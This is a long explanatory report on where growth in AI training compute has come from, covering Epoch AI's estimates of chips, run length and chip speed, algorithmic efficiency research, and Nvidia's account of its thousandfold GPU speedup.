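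To estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores, Epoch AI takes models whose compute it knows, fits a curve of score against compute for each test, and reads off the compute that matches the model's score. It then takes the median over all the tests. When it tried this on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method assumes that the model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the known ones, so a developer with better algorithms would seem to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now make up most leading models.

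The estimates can also change a lot. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Its table that runs to September 2025 lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26, more than three times as high, and Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26.

As with the older estimates, errors of this size have a limited effect on a long trend. If all the latest estimates were three times too high, the true growth rate over six years would be 4.2-fold a year instead of 5-fold. If they were three times too low, it would be 6-fold.

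Over a year or two, though, they matter a lot, and it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued into 2026. Before GPT-6 Astra, xAI's Grok 4 held the record, set in July 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The known record rose only 1.9-fold in 14 months, while growth of 5-fold a year would have raised it 6.5-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on undisclosed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

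Larger runs may simply be missing from the record. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, made a separate estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) from the clusters that developers probably had. Nesov assumed that the largest models of 2026 trained for three months on 200,000 H100s, at 40% utilization and with 8-bit numbers, for which each chip has a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s:

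200,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

Nesov thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was probably a model of this size. If the developer used 16-bit numbers instead, the result would be half as large. Even the higher figure is only 2.6 times Grok 4's.

Developers may also have preferred to use their chips for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large AI companies have put much of their compute into experiments that show which training methods work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained that developers want to be sure of their algorithms before committing to a long and costly run. Grok 4 illustrates some of the risk. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. The 5-fold rate is well supported up to about mid-2025. The evidence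 for the following year is thin, but it suggests slower growth in the largest single runs.

### The three factors

To find out where the growth came from, Epoch AI took the ten largest models at any time since 2018 and measured separate trends for the number of chips, the length of the training run and the speed of each chip. These are three of the four terms in the identity for training compute. Because they multiply, their logarithms add up, so the contribution of each one is

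share = logarithm of the factor's yearly growth ÷ sum of the three logarithms

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.525 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.425 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.344 | 27% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The three growth rates multiply to 3.65-fold a year, but Epoch AI measured 4.17-fold for training compute itself. They differ because each trend is based on a different set of models. A developer may disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse. When Epoch AI took only the models for which it had all three figures, multiplied the figures for each model and fitted a trend to the results, it found growth of 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17-fold.

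The evidence is too weak to attribute the gap to utilization, the fourth term. Epoch AI estimated that utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for some 7% of the growth. But it left utilization out because it had figures for only 22 models and the confidence interval ran from no growth to 1.2-fold. Utilization also has a ceiling that the other factors lack, since a chip cannot exceed 100% of its peak speed. A developer that starts at 40% can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most.

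The shares are fairly stable. The number of chips accounts for 48% when the analysis covers the five largest models instead of the ten largest. If the analysis starts in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year, which would raise its share to about a third if the other two factors' growth rates stayed the same.

Nesov's cluster estimates imply a higher share for chip speed. They start with GPT-4, which was rumored to have used 20,000 to 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and end with the 200,000 H100s of 2026. The number of chips rises about 9-fold and the speed of each almost 7-fold, so speed accounts for 46% of the growth. However, Nesov assumes that all runs last three months, so longer runs have no share. The switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers also accounts for a factor of 2 in the increase in chip speed.

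### What is left for design tools to explain

Even if AI design tools had produced the entire gain in speed per chip, they would have multiplied training compute by about 8 over six years. More chips and longer runs alone would have increased it 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 2.6-fold a year, or about 300-fold over the six years, compared with about 2,300-fold when faster chips are included. Crediting the tools with the entire gain in chip speed is far too generous, if only because Epoch AI's series starts in 2018 and Synopsys launched DSO.ai in 2020.

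The rate for chip speed is also interesting in itself. Growth of 1.41-fold a year is a doubling every two years, the same pace as Moore's law. The chips in the largest training runs did not get faster at an extraordinary rate, and almost everything by which training compute outgrew Moore's law came from using more of them for longer. (This says nothing about how much of the gain in speed came from transistors, since chip speed has several other sources.)

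The factors may not be independent. Better chips give a developer more compute for its money, which may be why it buys more of them. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and training compute 5-fold, so each dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute as the year before. By the same logarithmic method, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute and cheaper compute for 22%. The cost figures cannot show why developers spent more, and falling prices may well have helped. But with a constant budget, a developer's training compute would have grown by 43% a year rather than 400%.

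### How long a training run can last

Longer training runs account for a third of the growth and will probably be the first factor to stop adding to it. Runs for the five largest language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to another Epoch AI analysis, which covers 38 models. The same analysis puts the longest sensible run at about nine months.

This limit comes from opportunity cost. Imagine a developer that wants to release a model on a certain date and has to decide when to start training. Starting earlier allows more computing time, but it commits the run to older chips and older training methods. Epoch AI assumes that chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 3-fold. Waiting a year therefore makes each month of training 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as productive. The useful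 output of a run of L years that ends on the chosen date is proportional to

L × 4.05^(−L)

This is greatest when L = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A longer run would have achieved more by starting later. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, developers would reach the limit in May 2027, though any date between August 2025 and September 2029 is plausible.

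The result depends on what a developer can change during training. Epoch AI left out budget growth because it thinks engineers can add new chips mid-run. If they couldn't, developers would have even more reason to wait, since next year's budget would also buy a larger cluster. With budgets growing 3.5-fold a year, the best run length would then fall to about four and a half months. If engineers could also adopt better algorithms mid-run, much of the reason for the limit on run length would disappear.

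When runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

### Training compute and the supply of chips

The supply of chips has grown more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

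Training compute can grow faster than the 2.5-fold rate for new chip sales because developers can also train on the chips they already own or rent. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total installed computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, capacity at the largest single data center has also grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. If a developer trains on a cluster that grows 3.3-fold a year and each run lasts 1.4 times as long as the year before, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, which is within the confidence interval for the 5-fold trend.

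This can't go on indefinitely. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the installed total will eventually grow at that rate too, since recent purchases make up most of it. Once runs also stop getting longer, training compute can grow faster than 2.5-fold a year only if the largest runs use a growing share of the world's chips.

For now, that share is small. The 200,000 H100s in Nesov's estimate are a little over 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the operating total at about 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. The largest data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, a three-month run on the whole site would use roughly 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

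The leading developers don't control most of the world's chips either. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the median estimates for the end of 2025 are:

| Developer | Computing power in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
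| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together these come to 6.1 million, or 38% of the operating total. If chips take six months to come into use instead of three, the operating total falls to about 12 million and the share rises to half. The rest of the world's AI chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other workloads.

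The developers also use only part of their own capacity for training. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. So a developer could still make its biggest run considerably larger by taking chips from its other work, but it would then have to do fewer experiments or serve fewer customers.

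How long the leading developers can keep increasing their share of the world's computing power depends on how much faster they grow than everyone else. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates the effect by assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's computing power and that both growth rates continue. Their share would then double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. If other leading developers grew as fast, they would all reach the limit sooner.

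### The growth of spending

Developers have to outspend everyone else to gain that share. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

The cloud companies behind them build most of the data centers, and their budgets cannot grow as fast. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that in June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To continue beyond that point, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up their savings.

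Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers can no longer gain share, keeping their growth at 4-fold a year would require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Even doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

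If training compute becomes tied to the supply of chips, it will grow more slowly, and improvements to chips, including those from better design tools, will account for a larger share of the growth. The large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, these give 2.5-fold annual growth, the same as the measured growth in chip sales. Better chips account for 43% of that growth, compared with 27% of the growth in training compute. Nesov projects slower growth of this kind from 2028 to 2031, with the training compute of the largest models rising 11-fold in three years, or about 2.2-fold a year.

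## Algorithmic efficiency: progress that a count of operations leaves out

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, regardless of how good the model is. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train an equally good model with half the operations. The developer can then halve its training compute, or use the same amount and get a better model. Training compute doesn't grow in either case, even though the training method has improved.

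Analysts therefore measure algorithmic efficiency separately. They fix a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and track how much training compute developers need to reach it. If that amount halves, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same model with that year's algorithms.

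For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and its successor a year later with 5 × 10^26, in line with the 5-fold trend. Suppose also that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, a common estimate for language models. Efficiency then rises 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8-fold in the year, and the successor's effective compute is

5 × 10^26 × 2.8 = 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP

Effective compute is 14 times what it was the year before. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for 39% of the increase and training compute for 61%. If faster chips account for 27% of the growth in training compute, as in Epoch AI's analysis, they account for only about 16% of the growth in effective compute.

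### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Danny Hernandez studied efficiency two years after *AI and compute*, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper used AlexNet's accuracy as its fixed level. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that accuracy.

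By 2019 the best network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means that efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have produced an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. The networks that held the record differed in how they saved operations:

| Network | Total gain | Reduction in passes through the images | Reduction in operations per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1× | 1× | 1× |
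| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 11× | 0.38× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 8.2× | 1.35× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 3.8× | 5.5× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 4.5× | 5.5× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 22× | 2.0× |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it still came out ahead.

The 44-fold figure is sensitive to training details. AlexNet had reached almost its full accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks adjusted their weights over the course of training, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4. Progress on other tasks was sometimes much faster: in translation, the compute needed for a fixed quality fell 61-fold in three years.

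They nevertheless thought 44-fold was probably an underestimate, because the measurement starts with AlexNet. Earlier methods would have needed far more compute to match AlexNet, if they could have matched it at all, and the series leaves out that improvement.

Hernandez and Brown also made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. They multiplied OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in training compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. It combines the compute of a Go program with the efficiency of image recognition, and using Epoch AI's later figure for AlphaGo Zero would reduce it to about 35,000-fold.

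### Language models, 2012 to 2023

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated progress statistically, because retraining a decade of language models would cost far too much. They gathered published results from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had complete data for 231 models: the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and a score for predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older test collection. They used at most three models from any one paper.

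Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error L, called its loss, falls as the model and its dataset grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year's better algorithms act like a larger model and a larger dataset, so the effective values of N and D grow even when their actual values stay the same. They then estimated the yearly growth rates that best fitted their data. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, adding the growth rates of effective N and effective D gives the growth rate of effective compute due to algorithms.

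Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Even the slow end of this range is faster than Moore's law, but the range is wide. Over ten years, halving every 14 months gives a gain of about 380-fold, and halving every 5 months gives about 17 million-fold. In the example above, effective compute would grow between 9-fold and 26-fold in the year. They also found that growth in training compute had contributed more than algorithms to the improvement in language models.

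### Gains that grow with scale

The 8-month estimate assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents α and β could change. These fitted the data almost as well, so they couldn't tell from their dataset whether the assumption was right.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it by experiment. They took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed. They tested five kinds of component:

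- activation functions, which determine each artificial neuron's output
- positional encodings, which tell the model where each word stands
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range
- learning-rate schedules, which set how much the network changes at each step
- optimizers, which work out those changes

Most of these innovations saved less than a factor of 2. Together with the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, they saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped. Adding estimates from other papers for improvements the experiments did not cover, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold implied by the 8-month rate.

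To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated this to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, and estimated three factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale | Does it depend on scale? |
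|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| Other innovations | 2.6× | No |

The second factor comes from the "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Together the three factors multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. Measured logarithmically, the two factors that depend on scale account for 88% of the gain.

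The factor of 352 is the weakest part of this analysis. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines from 10^16 FLOP to a budget about a million times larger. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap with Transformers. The 22,000-fold estimate is also 6.5 times their total. They suggest that data, among other things, may explain the difference, and cite a 2025 analysis in which Whitfill argues that the 22,000-fold estimate may itself be ten times too high, because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported than the exact factor, since earlier experiments on speech showed the same pattern.

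This makes it harder to separate compute from algorithms. If a developer trained the same kind of Transformer every year, with no new ideas but 4.1 times as much compute each year, its algorithmic efficiency would seem to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The apparent progress comes from buying more chips and running them for longer, so some of the progress attributed to algorithms in the 8-month estimate may be the effect of scale. But it isn't due to compute alone, because the same chips would have achieved much less without the Transformer.

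Effective compute is a simple product, so it leaves out this dependence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which better algorithms improve a model only as long as the developer has enough compute to exploit them. For small training runs of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give.

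The distortion may be small over short periods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. At the old scale of 10^25, the new algorithms match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. Comparing each model with the previous year's, as Davidson guesses companies do, leaves much less room for error than comparing it with an LSTM from 2012. Outsiders can't check this because the companies have not published the data.

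### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published more recent evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

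OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. This means that the probability a typical model gave to the right token rose about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

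Under a scaling law, if effective compute grows at a steady rate, the reducible part of the loss shrinks by a steady percentage, so the loss falls by less each year. A sustained acceleration in that fall therefore suggests that OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining either started to grow much faster or jumped.

A jump is quite plausible. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once in a model code-named Spud, and used its spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. gw offers this as the default explanation and doesn't claim to know that it is true. The individual results fit it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, released almost three years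 earlier, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's total computing power had grown about 16-fold in 2024 and 2025, so it could have made its training runs much larger without any unusual improvement in chips.

The chart cannot settle the matter because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute. If the new models fell on the same curve as the old ones, extra compute would be enough to explain the faster progress. If they fell below it, better algorithms or data must have helped. That chart would still not show the contribution of better chips, since 10^27 FLOP is the same number of operations on old chips as on new ones. Measuring that contribution would require knowing which chips OpenAI used, how many, and for how long.

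The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's sample of code was small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the newer tokens are longer, the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look more sudden.

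Pretraining loss also leaves out everything developers do afterwards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's own loss curve and stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability.

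### Gains on the border between software and hardware

Some software improvements make operations faster without reducing the number a training run needs. FlashAttention, for example, performs the same calculation for a central step of the Transformer but moves less data in and out of the chip's memory, so the chip spends less time idle.

Ho and colleagues mention FlashAttention as an example of algorithmic progress, but their method can hardly detect it. They calculate compute from the number of parameters and the amount of data, and FlashAttention changes neither. Gundlach and colleagues place it outside their measure, while Hernandez and Brown exclude faster low-level code and shorter number formats. These gains appear in training compute instead. If programmers make the training code 20% faster, a cluster performs 20% more operations in the same time, so training compute rises without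 more or better chips.

| Improvement | Direct effect | Where analysts usually count it |
|---|---|---|
| Better network design or optimizer | Fewer operations for the same result | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Better training data | Fewer operations for the same result | Algorithmic efficiency, if they include it |
| Faster low-level code | Less waiting between operations | Training compute, through utilization |
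| Shorter number formats | Less time per operation | Training compute, through speed per chip |
| Better ways to split work across chips | Larger clusters become practical | Training compute, through utilization and the number of chips |

Researchers disagree about how much this kind of system optimization has contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of yearly model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed to reach a given score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and better model recipes by a factor of only 3.7. But they think research on models was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable at all, which the second figure does not measure. Larger runs tend to exhaust the chips' memory, become unstable or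 become very slow, and Patel and Han count FlashAttention among the innovations that reduced these problems.

Some evidence suggests a smaller contribution. Epoch AI found that utilization had risen only about 1.1-fold a year. Price-based estimates also give no sign of a large missing factor. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites one that derives a gain of about 3-fold a year from the falling price of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. This estimate should include savings from faster code, yet it is almost the same as the 2.8-fold that Ho and colleagues found without them. The comparison is crude, since their interval runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

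However, utilization may be a poor guide to the value of this work. As developers spread training over thousands of chips, the chips have to exchange more data, and utilization would have fallen if engineers had not kept improving the software. A rate that stays at 40% while clusters grow a hundredfold can therefore hide a lot of progress. Patel and Han seem right about what made large runs possible, but their argument gives no factor to combine with the 2.8-fold figure.

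Measuring cost instead of operations captures all of these gains, but mixes them with the effects of hardware. Hernandez and Brown describe a competition in which entrants cut the cost of training a network to a fixed accuracy on ImageNet from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The number of operations needed for about the same accuracy had fallen only by a factor of 10 in four years. Faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and better utilization all contributed to the difference, but the total cost doesn't show how much each did.

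Gains from shorter number formats are even harder to credit to chips or algorithms alone. Chip designers have to build circuits that handle 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, and AI researchers have to find ways to train with the shorter numbers without making the model worse. Analysts usually credit the whole gain to the chip, because the shorter format raises the peak speed on its data sheet.

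## Nvidia's GPUs: how much of a thousandfold gain came from transistors

Shorter number formats are also the largest item in Nvidia's own account of why its GPUs became faster. At Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip engineers, the company's chief scientist charted how many operations per second one GPU can perform during inference, when a trained model answers queries. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, began with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion, and ended with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. That is a gain of about 1,000 times in ten years, which Dally divided into four approximate factors:

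16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

"Process" is the contribution of manufacturing, here the move from the 28 nm node to the 5 nm node.

A year later, Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the chart to the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion operations per second, about 5,000 times as many as the K20X. As with training compute, the logarithm of each factor gives its share of the total:

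| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 (ten years) | Share | K20X to B200 (twelve years) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Die size | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× | 100% |

Process accounts for about 13% in both versions. The B200 also has two dies (pieces of silicon), each as large as the factory's equipment can print, so part of its speed comes from using more silicon. Dally puts the gain in operations per unit of energy at 1,250 times, a quarter of the gain in speed, so the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X.

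The gain for training is smaller, because developers often train with numbers that have more bits than those they use for inference. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists the H100's peak speed as about 990 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers without sparsity. That is about 250 times the speed of the K20X.

### Shorter numbers, larger instructions and skipped zeros

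The K20X calculated with 32-bit numbers. Its successors added 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and the B200 added a 4-bit one. Multiplying shorter numbers takes a much smaller circuit. On an old 45 nm process, according to Dally, a multiplier for 32-bit floating-point numbers occupies 7,700 square micrometers and uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per multiplication. A multiplier for 8-bit whole numbers occupies 282 square micrometers and uses 0.2 picojoules. About 27 of the small circuits fit in the space of one large one, and each uses about an eighteenth of the energy. Short numbers also take up less memory and less time to move. They are less accurate, since 8 bits can represent only 256 values, but researchers have found that neural networks usually tolerate this.

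Complex instructions reduce the cost of telling the chip what to do. Before a GPU can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers it applies to. Dally estimates that these steps take about 30 picojoules, however much work the instruction then does. When each instruction performs a single multiplication and addition, nearly all the energy goes into the preparation. Nvidia's engineers therefore created instructions that do much more at once:

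| Instruction | Energy for the calculation | Share of all energy spent on preparation |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition (16-bit) | 1.5 picojoules | 95% |
| Four multiplications, added together | 6 picojoules | 83% |
| Matrix multiplication (16-bit) | 110 picojoules | 21% |
| Matrix multiplication (8-bit) | 160 picojoules | 16% |

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Nvidia introduced special units for this, called tensor cores, with the V100 in 2017. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), an early tensor core multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in one clock cycle. Each of the 16 results takes four multiplications, so the core completed 64 multiply-and-add operations per cycle, while an ordinary core completed one.

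Sparsity means that many of the numbers in a matrix are zero. A chip can save time by skipping multiplications by zero, but only if it can locate the zeros. Since the A100 of 2020, Nvidia's chips have supported a fixed pattern in which at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero. The chip skips half the multiplications and, at best, finishes in half the time. This doubling is the least reliable of Dally's factors because it applies only to models that developers have pruned to fit the pattern. US export rules exclude sparsity from their measure of a chip's performance.

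### Why denser transistors count for so little

Doubling every two years for ten years would give a 32-fold gain, but Dally credits manufacturing with a 2.5-fold gain. Nvidia has some reason to give its own engineers more credit than its manufacturer, TSMC. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), Nvidia's report on the talk, presents manufacturing's small share as proof of how much ingenuity each new chip now requires. But speed rose less than transistor density for a good physical reason.

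*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that a circuit on the 5 nm node takes up about a fifth of the area it needed on the 16 nm node, so 5.3 times as many transistors fit on a chip of the same size. Each transistor uses about a third as much power, so running them all at the old speed would take 1.8 times as much power as before. With a fixed power budget, only about three times as many transistors could run at once at that speed, and fewer if they ran faster.

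Until about 2006, transistors used less power as they shrank, so a chip of the same size could hold more of them without using more power. This pattern is called Dennard scaling. Since it ended, heat has limited chips, especially large ones. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) estimated that an 800-square-millimeter chip on the 5 nm node could do about 1,000 times as much work as a small 45 nm chip if power were unlimited, but only about 300 times as much with a limit of 800 watts.

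Dally's division also hides some of the benefit of density, because tensor cores and extra multipliers need transistors too. A comparison on a single chip gives a rough idea of how much. Epoch AI found that the H100 handles 8-bit numbers on its tensor cores about 30 times as fast as 32-bit numbers on its ordinary cores. Its peak for the 8-bit format is about 2,000 trillion operations per second without sparsity, so its peak for the 32-bit format is about 67 trillion. This is 17 times the speed of the K20X, with the same number format and no tensor cores:

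17 (everything else) × 30 (formats and tensor cores) × 2 (sparsity) ≈ 1,000

By this method, formats and instructions together contributed a factor of 30, whereas Dally's figures give 200. The factor of 17 reflects larger chips, higher power and better circuit design as well as denser transistors. Even if all of it came from denser transistors, their share of the thousandfold gain would be 41%. The true share depends on how one divides the credit between better circuit design and the larger number of circuits, but it is probably less than half.

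Peak speed also overstates what users gain from a denser node, since programs spend part of their time waiting for memory. *Defying Moore* models a move from 12 nm to 3 nm for a language model that spends 64% of its time calculating, 26% moving data to and from memory, and 10% on other delays. Denser and faster transistors speed up the calculations 14.5-fold and the delays perhaps 2.6-fold, but leave the memory as it was. The overall gain is

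1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

The same model estimates that moving from 7 nm to 3 nm makes the program only 1.45 times as fast. For six standard AI programs, the article's model predicted speedups from the V100 to the A100 that were equal to or somewhat above the measured ones, so these estimates are more likely to be too high than too low.

### Where a design tool would appear

Dally's factors do not include design tools, and his list could not show their contribution separately. A design tool makes a chip faster by fitting more circuits into the same area, shortening the wires or reducing power, so its benefit appears under the circuits it improved.

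Nvidia's researchers, for example, used reinforcement learning to design small circuits for basic arithmetic, and reported that these were smaller and faster than those from leading commercial tools. According to The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of computing, the H100's generation of chips has nearly 13,000 instances of such circuits. Any speed they added is already counted in the thousandfold gain, probably under number formats or instructions. Dally's talk also describes an experimental 5 nm chip that calculates with 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia created using MAGNet, a program that generates designs for AI chips. The chip is very efficient, but nobody could tell from its efficiency alone how much came from MAGNet and how much from the short numbers.

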